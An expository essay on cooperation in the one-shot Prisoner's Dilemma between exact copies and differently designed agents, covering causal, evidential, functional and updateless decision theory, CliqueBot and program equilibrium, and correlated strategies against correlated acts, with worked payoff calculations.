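# Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma between agents of different design: exact copies and linked strategies

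## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and the argument from identical reasoning

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if neither does. It is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. Albert Tucker devised the accompanying story, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both serve a token one. Staying silent is cooperating, and confessing is defecting.

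In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the players meet once, choose without communicating and cannot make binding agreements. They therefore lack the best-understood reason to cooperate, which is that players in a repeated game can reward or punish each other's earlier choices. Exact copies may still have a reason to cooperate, because whatever one concludes, the other concludes too. It is harder to say how much of this reason remains when the players are built differently, and people who accept the argument for copies disagree about it.

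### The payoffs and the case for defecting

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label these payoffs R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), S for the "sucker" who cooperates alone (0), T for the temptation to defect alone (4) and P for the punishment of mutual defection (1). Any four numbers with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs here fit an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each must either keep their own cap or give it away. If each player values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, they each end up with 3 if they exchange caps and 1 if both keep them. A player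 who keeps their cap and receives the other's has 4, and one who gives and receives nothing has 0. A player who cooperates therefore loses 1 and gives the other player 3.

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, but two players who follow this argument get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which each player would do worse by switching alone. To follow the argument for defecting, a player needs to know only their own payoffs, not whether the other player is rational or what the other player wants.

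### Playing against a twin

The argument assumes, however, that the other player's move stays fixed while one's own varies. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a case that challenges this assumption, in which an agent plays against her psychological twin. Both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations, but they are in separate rooms and neither can affect what the other does. In the original, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. The payoffs in the table above work equally well for this case.

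If the twin is an exact copy, running the same program on the same decision-relevant input, the two players cannot act differently. The only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1. The agent can then reason that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so she had better conclude in favour of cooperating. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality". Whether it is sound depends on what an agent should hold fixed when evaluating a choice, and the main decision theories disagree about that.

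Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The agent's choice does not affect her twin's, so she assigns some probability p to her twin's cooperating and uses the same p for both of her options. Defecting is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and cooperating is worth 3p. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets 1.

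Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome, counting the act itself as evidence. If the agent learned that she had cooperated, she would expect her twin to have cooperated too, which gives her a payoff of 3. If she learned that she had defected, she would expect her twin to have defected, which gives her 1, so EDT recommends that she cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, appeals to this intuition by asking whether you would really defect if you knew that you and your partner invariably, "or even merely usually", decide alike.

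Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision algorithm everywhere it runs. She treats her decision as the value of a mathematical function and asks which value would lead to the best outcome. Her twin computes the same function, so either both cooperate or both defect. She gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so she cooperates.

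The objection to CDT here is that it miscalculates the expected payoffs. An agent who gives her twin an even chance of cooperating will value defection at 2.5 and cooperation at 1.5, though she can already work out that defecting will yield 1 and cooperating 3. Causal theorists reply that her choice does not affect her twin's move, and that defecting adds 1 whichever move the twin makes. David Lewis, a defender of the causal view, argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she foresaw that the agent would leave a second box, containing a thousand dollars, untouched. Causal theorists take both boxes and explain the wealth of people who take one by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she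 rewards a predictable act, however the agent arrives at it, and that every agent is free to perform that act. Neither side has a conclusive argument, but the question of agents with different designs does not require one. What matters for that question is that EDT and FDT reach the same verdict by different reasoning.

EDT and FDT give different recommendations in the smoking lesion problem. The problem supposes that smoking is harmless, but that a hidden lesion makes people love smoking and also causes lung cancer in 99% of its carriers, compared with a rate of 1% in everyone else. Standard EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. FDT recommends smoking, because the presence of the lesion does not depend on what the agent's decision algorithm returns. A twin and a lesion can both correlate with what an agent does, but only the twin runs her algorithm.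 This distinction makes no practical difference when the other player is an exact copy. When the other player only resembles the agent, someone has to decide whether the resemblance is more like her connection to a twin or to a lesion.

Wei Dai proposed a fourth theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), on the discussion forum LessWrong. According to the forum's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, a UDT agent chooses the whole map from inputs to acts that looks best from its prior (its beliefs before it observed anything), and then follows that map. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself because the copy follows the same map.

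Neither of these last two theories requires identical code. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate prediction of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design and still give equivalent answers to the same sum. If one calculator is slightly unreliable, the link between their answers weakens but does not disappear. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, considers an agent with source code S and a program elsewhere that calls a different subroutine, S′, instead of S. S′ always returns what S would return on the same input, so choosing the output of S also settles the output of S′. He also allows for an S′ that agrees with S on only some inputs. He does not provide a way to work out how far such a link extends in a given case. The theory leaves that to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and he presents the handling of mathematical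 uncertainty as an open problem.

### What can differ between two agents

An agent's design here means everything that determines how it decides: its decision theory, code, approximations, beliefs and goals. Differences in design range from trivial to total. Adding a comment to one copy's source code, for example, is a trivial difference. The two programs still return the same act on every input, so the argument from identical reasoning still applies. Only an agent that compares source code character by character, such as the program CliqueBot, would treat the two as different.

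Approximation matters more. As the forum author SMK points out in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022), no real agent can carry out the calculations that an ideal decision theory requires. One agent might estimate expected payoffs by random sampling while another uses rules of thumb when planning becomes intractable, so two agents following the same theory can act differently. SMK also argues that under FDT as usually formulated, even a slight difference of this kind prevents cooperation. Unequal computing power also makes different acts more likely. The agent with more of it can follow the ideal theory in more situations, and would have to give up accuracy to match a weaker partner's method.

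Beliefs can differ too, including beliefs about the partner. Two agents may in fact reason alike while one of them doubts it, and an agent who does not know that the argument from identical reasoning applies cannot use it. Goals can also differ. The game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma as long as each player's own payoffs run in the order T > R > P > S, and payoffs need not be compared between players. But players with different payoffs face different decision problems, so they are no longer running the same program on the same input. SMK suggests that ideal agents could avoid this problem by choosing a policy for both positions in the game before considering which one is theirs, but expects the problem to return when agents only approximate the ideal. In the most extreme case, the agents use different decision theories. If a UDT agent plays the one-shot game against a CDT agent, with no way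 to inspect it, the CDT agent will defect.

### An exchange about slightly different code

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai lists problems that UDT raised, including one about a mixed population. Most agents in it use UDT or something close to it, and a few use CDT. Nobody knows which agents use CDT, and the agents are paired at random for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The CDT agents do better. If one agent in ten uses CDT and the UDT agents all cooperate, a UDT agent can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and a CDT agent can expect 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. The UDT agents still have no reason as a group to stop cooperating, since they would get only 1 each if they all defected.

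One commenter thought the set-up was contrived because cooperation would break down as soon as UDT agents could silently change their own code. Dai disagreed, arguing that a UDT agent considering turning itself into a CDT agent would take its decision to imply that the other UDT agents were doing the same, and would see that it stood to lose. The commenter then suggested that if a UDT agent with slightly different code were added to a group of UDT agents with identical source code, it might defect. On this view, the CDT agent has an advantage because it can decide differently from the rest of the population, and any agent with that ability would have the same advantage.

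In the table, the odd agent gets 4 if it defects while its partner cooperates, and 3 if both cooperate. Whether it can count on its partner to cooperate when it defects depends on whether the small difference in code makes its choice independent of the others' choices. If it does, the dominance argument applies again. If the others will follow the same reasoning as the odd agent, they will defect too, and it will get 1. The difference in code alone does not determine which case holds.

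Dai replied that the general hope is that agents will cooperate even if their code differs slightly, or even greatly, as long as they all use UDT or something close to it. Otherwise, Dai argued, the claim that UDT agents cooperate in the one-shot game would be false or matter little in practice, since "why would all UDT agents have the exact same source code?" A commenter answered that one might well hope so, but was not sure it was true.

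A commenter in the thread also distinguished at least two potential sources of cooperation, symmetry between the agents and mutual knowledge of source code. This distinction bears on nearly every later proposal. The commenter expected symmetry to be fragile, so that small changes in the code or a difference between the two players' situations could destroy it. Cooperation based on mutual knowledge of code doesn't need symmetry, but it does require the agents to have that knowledge. In Dai's mixed population they have only part of it, because they know the proportions of each type but can't tell which agent is which. The commenter also had an intuition, not yet explained, that similarity might be less fragile when one party simulates the other, as Newcomb's predictor does, than when two agents happen to be alike.

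Nobody in the exchange could settle the matter by calculation. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, which would turn the link between its decision and another agent's into a well-defined mathematical question. But that question relies on conditionals such as "if my algorithm returned *defect*, then the other one would ...", and how to define them is one of the problems Dai listed, most of which he described as wide open.

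The answer matters because exact copies are rare. Two agents from different developers will differ in their code, and even two that started out alike may later differ in computing power or what they have observed. If cooperation requires an exact copy, the argument from identical reasoning applies to almost none of the encounters agents are likely to have.

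## Agents that cooperate only with exact copies

An agent may cooperate only with its exact copies because it follows a rule to compare the other agent's code with its own and cooperate only if they match. Or it may use a decision theory that finds a link between its choice and another agent's only where both run the same algorithm, as SMK argues FDT does in its usual formulation. Adding a comment to one agent's code stops the code from matching but doesn't remove this link, because the algorithm stays the same. The rule also requires access to the other player's code, which players in the ordinary one-shot game don't have. But it needs no account of what one agent's choice implies about another's, and its behaviour is easy to work out exactly.

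### CliqueBot

The rule belongs to a program game, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns an act, and the players collect the payoffs for those acts. The program that cooperates only with copies is very short:

```
CliqueBot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == my_code:
        return Cooperate
    else:
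        return Defect
```

The name CliqueBot comes from *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, and refers to the clique of identical programs that cooperate with one another. Preston McAfee had already described such a program in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, called it the MIRROR strategy, and learned of McAfee's result only as his own paper was about to go to print. Ariel Rubinstein also described it in his book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998). Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced the field's central term. A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs from which neither player gains by switching alone.

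Howard wanted to examine the argument from identical reasoning, which he traced to Anatol Rapoport's work in the 1960s, without getting into free will or backward causation. He therefore replaced the assumption that the players know each other to be rational with the assumption that they know each other's programs, an idea he took from the game theorist Ken Binmore. He imagined a tournament of masked players who cannot recognise one another as individuals but can see how their opponents think. Suppose five CliqueBots and five programs that always defect enter, and each program plays every other once. With the payoffs used here, a CliqueBot gets 3 from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 17. A defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9.

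Comparing the texts of two programs always finishes. A more obvious entry for this tournament would simulate its opponent and then choose the best reply, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

### How a program can refer to its own code

The pseudocode doesn't show where `my_code` comes from. A program can't simply contain a full copy of its own text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by building self-reference into the programming language. The keyword MY PROGRAM stands for the text of the program it appears in, so his program for the Prisoner's Dilemma only has to check whether the two submitted files are equal.

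Howard showed that a program can manage without this help. His program consists of instructions followed by a quotation of those instructions. It checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted instructions, and then that the rest is the same instructions inside quotation marks. The quotation contains the instructions but not itself, so the text stays finite. His BASIC version has eighteen lines of instructions and eighteen lines of data that repeat them.

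Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can use its own code in its computation. For any computable function f of two arguments, there is a program e that returns f(e, x) on every input x. To obtain CliqueBot, let f(e, x) be "cooperate" if x = e and "defect" otherwise. Nakayama uses this argument in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* to prove that such a program exists.

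### Why two CliqueBots are in equilibrium

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, B, the texts differ and the other player's CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if B defects, 0 if B cooperates, and something in between if B randomises. Either player therefore loses at least 2 by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The proof relies only on B's text being different, so it covers every possible B. It also works for other Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, because the player who switches gets at most P, which is always less than R.

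In the program game, the other program reads the submitted text before it acts, so the argument that defection dominates cooperation, which takes the other player's act as fixed, doesn't apply to the choice of program. Submitting CliqueBot causes an opposing CliqueBot to cooperate, which gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to submit it. Suppose such a player thinks the other will submit CliqueBot with probability q and a program that always defects with probability 1 − q. CliqueBot then has an expected payoff of 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q, and no other program has an expected payoff above 1. The player makes this calculation, but CliqueBot does not. Filan remarks in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that programs like this have their rule hard-coded and do not maximise expected utility.

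Mutual defection remains possible. If both players submit a program that always defects, neither can do better by switching, because no program earns more than 1 against it. Nakayama, who uses the same payoffs, compares three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and cooperate only with copies. Only the last is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group playing another strategy cannot invade a population that plays it. A few CliqueBots can invade a population of defectors, because they lose nothing to the defectors and gain 2 whenever they meet each other.

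### The folk theorem for program games

Tennenholtz extended the construction to games with any finite number of players and strategies. He proved that the payoffs obtainable in program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. A list of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can produce it by some combination of strategies, including independently randomised ones. It is individually rational if every player gets at least their threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who makes the best available reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because a player who faces certain defection can still get 1 by defecting.

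Tennenholtz proves that any such payoffs are obtainable by writing one text for all the players to submit. The text assigns a strategy to each player and lists, for each possible deviator, the strategies with which the others can hold that player to their threat point. When a program runs, it looks up its player's number and compares every other submitted text with its own. If they all match, it plays its assigned strategy. If player i's text differs, it plays its part in punishing player i. Player i then gets at most the threat point, and the assigned strategies would have given at least that much, so no one gains by deviating.

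Folk theorems for repeated games rely on the same kind of threat, but players in those games punish a deviation in later rounds, while programs that read each other before acting can punish it even in a single-round game.

The identity test makes this proof easy. A single comparison detects every deviation, so the other programs never have to predict what an unfamiliar program will do or check whether it is harmless. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, observes that earlier, less fragile approaches were not enough to prove the theorem for games with any number of players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof "very brittle".

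The theorem also shows that many outcomes besides mutual cooperation are stable, so the players still have to agree on a text. For example, a text could have the row player always cooperate and the column player cooperate half the time. Row's expected payoff would be 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, and column's would be 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. If both submit this text, row has no reason to switch, because row would get at most 1 with any other program.

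### How small a difference prevents cooperation

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the simplest example of the rule's fragility, in which two CliqueBots differ only by a comment. If each program compares the other's text with its own, neither finds a match, so both defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. Critch notes that the same thing happens if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentions two more such differences, an extra space and a reversed condition (if the texts differ, defect, and otherwise cooperate). LaVictoire and colleagues point out that even the first programs of this type would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC while McAfee specified a formula in the language of recursion theory.

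The commented program can do even worse if it recognises copies by a stored quotation, as Howard's does. Suppose someone adds the comment but forgets to update the quotation. The new program still checks for the original text, so it cooperates with the original CliqueBot, which defects. The new program's player gets 0 and the other gets 4. Two copies of the new program defect against each other, because each contains a comment that the quotation lacks. The new program returns the same act as the original on every input, but it does worse when the two meet because it reads the original text while the original reads the text with the comment.

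Howard recognised that tiny differences between programs would divide a population into types that cooperate only among themselves, and LaVictoire and colleagues compare the result to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". If ten variants are equally common in a large population and players meet at random, a CliqueBot's average payoff is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 3 if everyone used the same text. Evolutionary stability doesn't prevent this division, because it protects whichever variant is already established. A population of one variant excludes a newcomer whose program has an extra space just as effectively as it excludes a defector.

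CliqueBot therefore cooperates with no other design. It gets 4 against a program that always cooperates and 1 against one that always defects. It also gets 1 against FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. CliqueBot defects against FairBot, so no such proof exists, and FairBot defects too. Mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3. CliqueBot's strictness makes it unexploitable, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines as meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

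### Comparing code after normalising it

A program that compares texts can look for a text other than its own. Howard describes a pair of programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither cooperates with a copy of itself. A program could also carry a list of approved texts. LaVictoire and colleagues find this inadequate, because the programmers behind any two cooperating programs must have anticipated each other, and each must make sure that every program on their list would cooperate in return.

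A more general repair is to put both texts into a standard form before comparing them. The program might delete comments and spacing and rename variables in order of appearance. Nakayama gives conditions under which this works. He defines a relation of kinship between programs. Two programs might be kin, for instance, if both were made by adding redundant instructions to the same original program. A fixed algorithm must be able to decide in finitely many steps whether two programs are kin, and if A is kin to B and B is kin to C, then A must be kin to C. Under these conditions there is a program that cooperates with its kin and defects against everyone else, and all its kin do the same. The family can be infinite. The equilibrium proof still works, because a player who switches to another member of the family still gets 3, and one who switches to an outsider gets at most 1.

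If the standard form discards anything that affects behaviour, a defector could pass the test. Filan took part in a program tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program containing a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalls that the winner of an earlier tournament contained the kind of words that other programs checked for, but defected anyway. Howard compares such recognition to the "green-beard effect" in evolutionary biology, where a gene gives its carriers a conspicuous label and a tendency to help others with that label. Mutants that have the label but don't help can exploit the rest. CliqueBot's label is its whole program, so any program with that label is also a CliqueBot and cooperates with other copies.

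Normalising would deal with comments, spacing and perhaps the reversed condition, but Nakayama proves that for any decidable test of kinship, some program outside the family acts as its members do on every input. That program cooperates with the members, they defect against it, and its player gets 0. Members of different families also defect against each other. Two designers who normalise their programs no longer have to write the same text, but they must agree on what counts as the same program. If one works in C++ and the other in Python, they must also agree on a translation.

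### Comparing what the programs do

No general method lets an agent ignore the text and cooperate with exactly those programs that return the same act as its own program on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do.

No algorithm can determine in general whether a program behaves the same as CliqueBot. Given any computation M, one can write a program that acts like CliqueBot, except that it reverses its move if M finishes within as many steps as the opponent's code has characters. This program matches CliqueBot on every input if M never finishes, but differs on all sufficiently long inputs if M does finish. A general test of equal behaviour could therefore be used to determine whether any given computation finishes, which no algorithm can do.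 Limiting the length of programs would make the test possible in principle, since there would be only finitely many inputs to try, but their number grows exponentially with the permitted length. Testing a sample of inputs takes less computation, but a program could pass the sample and then defect in the actual game.

If a CliqueBot and its commented variant each compare the other's text with their own, they behave differently, because each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. Even a perfect test of behaviour would therefore classify them as different. Filan makes this point about the program with the reversed condition.

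To play the game, it would be enough for a program to predict what its opponent will do in this one encounter. Programs that simulate their opponents or search for proofs about them try to do this, and Cooper and colleagues note that simulation-based programs respond identically to any two opponents that act the same. If programs compared complete behaviour instead of source text, their designers would not have to agree on a text or a programming language. The designers would still have to give their programs the same response to every opponent, including each other, so they would need to have coordinated on cooperation already.

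### Delegating to a common program

CliqueBot compares the submitted programs, not the agents that submitted them. Two agents with different decision theories, beliefs and computing power can therefore submit the same CliqueBot, cooperate and get 3 each. Howard proposes a version in which only the subroutine for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma has to match. Each program finds the other's subroutine and cooperates if it is identical to its own. The rest of each program may differ and may even keep records of earlier games, as long as the subroutine doesn't use them. Howard offers this partly as a reply to the objection that two identical programs are really one individual and so face no dilemma.

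Players with different goals can still delegate to identical programs, because one text can contain separate instructions for each player. Tennenholtz's programs look up their player's number to determine which instructions to follow.

Delegation works only if it is binding. If an agent can wait for the other side's program to cooperate before choosing its own act, it can defect and get 4, and the dominance argument applies again. Howard's subroutine has the same problem, because the surrounding program might ignore what the subroutine returns. Rice's theorem rules out a general method of checking arbitrary code for this, so a workable scheme would probably need a fixed format, or a trusted machine that runs the common program and carries out its decision. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* discusses program equilibrium alongside legal contracts in which each party's commitment depends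 on the other's. These contracts also need some means of enforcement.

The players must also choose the same text. If they can talk beforehand, one can name a program and ask the other to submit it, as Oesterheld suggests to Filan. He expects coordination to be much harder when people write their programs independently and at different times, especially if the programs have to do more than play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The players may also prefer different texts. One text gives the column player 3.5 and the row player 1.5, and another gives each player 3, so column would prefer the first and row the second. If they cannot communicate, each has to predict which text a differently designed agent will pick, so they again face the problem that delegation was supposed to solve.

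## Correlated acts and correlated strategies

Most agents that meet in a one-shot game cannot submit programs to a common machine or read each other's code, so any reason they have to cooperate must come from a correlation between their decisions. This can mean a correlation between their acts or between the strategies that produce those acts. Only a correlation between strategies resembles the link between exact copies.

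### Two definitions

A strategy maps what an agent observes to an act, or to probabilities over acts. An execution is one run of a strategy, including the act it produces.

Execution-level correlation is statistical dependence between two agents' acts in particular runs, with both strategies held fixed. The acts are correlated if the probability that both agents cooperate differs from the product of their individual probabilities of cooperating. For example, if each cooperates half the time, independent acts would produce mutual cooperation in a quarter of the runs.

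Strategy-level correlation is dependence between the agents' strategies. Let x be the first agent's probability of cooperating and y the second's. The strategies are correlated if a different choice of x goes with a different choice of y. In the strongest case, y always equals x. The definition leaves open whether "goes with" means that one choice is evidence of the other or logically requires it. EDT and FDT disagree on this point.

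Neither label is standard in the literature. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses "correlated strategy" for a random variable whose values are combinations of acts, which is an execution-level correlation. The essay *A Case for Cooperation* promises to analyse players whose mixed strategies are correlated, but the parameter it introduces measures how often their acts agree. (A mixed strategy is one that assigns probabilities to acts.)

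The test for execution-level correlation has to hold the strategies fixed, because shared strategies can make independent acts look correlated when data from different pairs of agents are pooled. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability 0.9 in half of all pairs and 0.1 in the other half, and every agent draws independently. Within any single pair, one agent's act then carries no information about the other's. Across all pairs, however, each agent cooperates half the time and both cooperate in 41% of games, instead of the 25% expected if their acts were uncorrelated.

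### A shared probability with independent draws

Two agents may share the strategy "cooperate with probability p" but draw their random numbers independently. An observer who knows p then cannot predict one agent's act any better by seeing the other's. If p is 0.5, each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of the runs, just as it would if two strangers each tossed a coin.

Two agents' strategies may be linked even when their acts are independent. With the standard payoffs, an agent who cooperates with probability x against one who cooperates with probability y has an expected payoff of 1 − x + 3y. If both probabilities are 0.5, the agent gets 2. Raising x to 0.6 lowers the payoff to 1.9 if y stays at 0.5, but increases it to 2.2 if y also rises to 0.6. The acts are independent in both cases, so correlation between them doesn't determine whether raising x is worthwhile.

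Raising p changes both agents' strategies only if both depend on the same p, rather than on two separate values that happen to be equal. A developer who ships two agents with p = 0.5 can change the setting for both. If one agent later revises its own setting, the other's changes too only if the other agent goes through the same reasoning.

Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, extend Hofstadter's superrationality to mixed strategies by having all players use the same probabilities, though each player still randomizes independently. They call a strategy superrational if it gives everyone the highest expected payoff among the cases where all players use the same strategy. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) similarly defines a "Hofstadter equilibrium" as the best outcome on the diagonal of the payoff table, where all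 players do the same thing. It attributes the correlation between superrational players to their identical reasoning, not to any causal effect.

In some games, players who share a strategy need to act differently. Tohmé and Viglizzo discuss Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, in which each of n people may send a letter, and anyone who is the only sender wins $1,000,000. If everyone sends a letter, or nobody does, no one wins. The best shared strategy is to send a letter with probability 1/n. With ten players, exactly one letter arrives about 39% of the time, so each player's expected winnings are about $38,700.

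Exact copies of a deterministic program are the extreme case of linked strategies without execution-level correlation. If the program always cooperates, each copy cooperates with probability 1, and the probability that both cooperate is also 1. Their acts are not statistically correlated, because neither ever varies. The argument from identical reasoning therefore relies entirely on what would happen if the program returned something else.

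### A public coin

Suppose two agents watch the same coin, and each cooperates if it lands heads and defects if it lands tails. Their acts match every time. With a fair coin, each gets a payoff of 3 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 2.

One agent can nevertheless change strategy without the other. If the first agent starts to defect whatever the coin shows, and the second continues to follow it, the first gets 4 on heads and 1 on tails, for an average of 2.5. The second gets an average of 0.5. The perfect match between their acts came from the coin and gave the second agent no protection. (If the two agents were exact copies following a public coin, their strategies would be linked too, but the link would come from their shared program.)

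Game theorists study such arrangements under the name of correlated equilibrium. Aumann proposed the approach in 1974 by adding to a game a space of states of the world, which Forges and Ray (2024) call "extraneous" in *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots*. In the 1987 version, a random device selects a combination of acts and suggests to each player their own act. The players need not see one another's suggestions. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the suggestions while everyone else follows them.

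Correlated equilibrium can improve on independent choice in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or go straight. In Aumann's example, each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A device selects, with equal probability, one of the three outcomes in which at least one driver yields, and gives each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will yield, and would lose 1 by yielding too. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or go straight, so yielding is worth 4 on average and going straight 3.5. Both therefore follow their instructions and average 5, compared with about 4.67 in the equilibrium where each driver randomises independently.

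In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no device can make cooperation stable in this way. A player advised to cooperate would still gain 1 by defecting, however likely the advice makes the other player's cooperation. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore for the device always to tell both players to defect. The same reasoning excludes strictly dominated acts from the correlated equilibria of any game. In *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, Huang, Kline and Man (2025) propose a refinement, based on errors by the mediator, that also excludes weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The refinement makes no difference here, because cooperation is strictly dominated and so already excluded.

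Aumann also proves that if players share a prior, and each maximises expected payoff given their information in every state of the world, their acts have the distribution of a correlated equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such players always defect, however similar they are. Under the theorem's definition of rationality, the probabilities of the other players' acts stay fixed when a player considers a different act. This excludes the link on which the argument from identical reasoning depends, so the theorem doesn't refute that argument.

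Correlated equilibrium, as Frahm (2015) describes it, assumes that players choose their strategies independently, even though their acts may be correlated. He argues that they can do so only if they are uncertain about one another's strategies. By distinguishing games with such uncertainty from games without it, he aims to explain both the cooperative and the non-cooperative solution of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If he is right, correlated equilibrium gives the wrong analysis for players who know that their strategies are linked. A causal theorist would reply that knowing the other player's strategy doesn't let a player influence it.

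### When the random draws matter

If both agents cooperate with probability p and draw independently, both cooperate with probability p², exactly one cooperates with probability 2p(1 − p), and both defect with probability (1 − p)². Each agent is equally likely to be the lone cooperator or the lone defector, so the expected payoff is

p²R + p(1 − p)(S + T) + (1 − p)²P.

If they instead follow a public coin that lands heads with probability p, they never act differently, and the expected payoff is

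pR + (1 − p)P.

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves p(1 − p)(T + S − R − P). Independent draws are therefore better than a public coin if the two payoffs from acting differently total more than the two from acting alike. In the standard table both sums are 4, so both arrangements give an expected payoff of 1 + 2p. This is highest at p = 1, so agents with linked strategies should cooperate with certainty.

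If T rises from 4 to 7 and the other payoffs stay the same, each agent's expected payoff from independent draws is now 1 + 5p − 3p². This is highest at p = 5/6, where each agent gets 37/12, or about 3.08, while certain cooperation still gives 3. The agents do slightly better by defecting a sixth of the time because a lone defector gets 7. They share the benefit on average, since each is equally likely to be the lone defector.

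The table below compares the average payoff to each agent under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | T = 4 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Each cooperates with probability 5/6, drawing independently | 2.67 | 3.08 |
| A public coin makes both cooperate with probability 5/6, and otherwise both defect | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| A fair public coin decides which one cooperates while the other defects | 2 | 3.5 |

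Many definitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma exclude payoffs like those in the right-hand column by adding the condition that 2R must exceed T + S. If players must share the same probability of cooperating, certain cooperation is best as long as 2R is at least T + S, and a mixed strategy is better when 2R is lower. Tohmé and Viglizzo's own Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 5, satisfies the condition, so these players would cooperate for certain. Aumann's example does not satisfy it, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 6 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. He notes that using a fair coin to decide who defects would give each player an average of 3. This isn't an equilibrium either, because the player chosen to cooperate gains by defecting.

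*A Case for Cooperation* makes a similar calculation. It first assumes that two rational players with identical payoffs will choose the same probability of cooperating, and finds the best shared probability. It then allows the players' acts to be imperfectly correlated because of common influences such as upbringing, and presents this as a more general model. But the first model links the players' strategies and draws their acts independently, while the second correlates the acts themselves.

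The essay's author later explained the correlation by supposing that someone puts the same letter, C or D, in two envelopes and sends one to each player. A player who opens one envelope learns what is in the other without affecting it. If the letter is only advice, the player can ignore it and defect, as with the public coin. The analogy supports cooperation only if the letter stands for the player's decision itself and it is legitimate to choose an act for what it would reveal.

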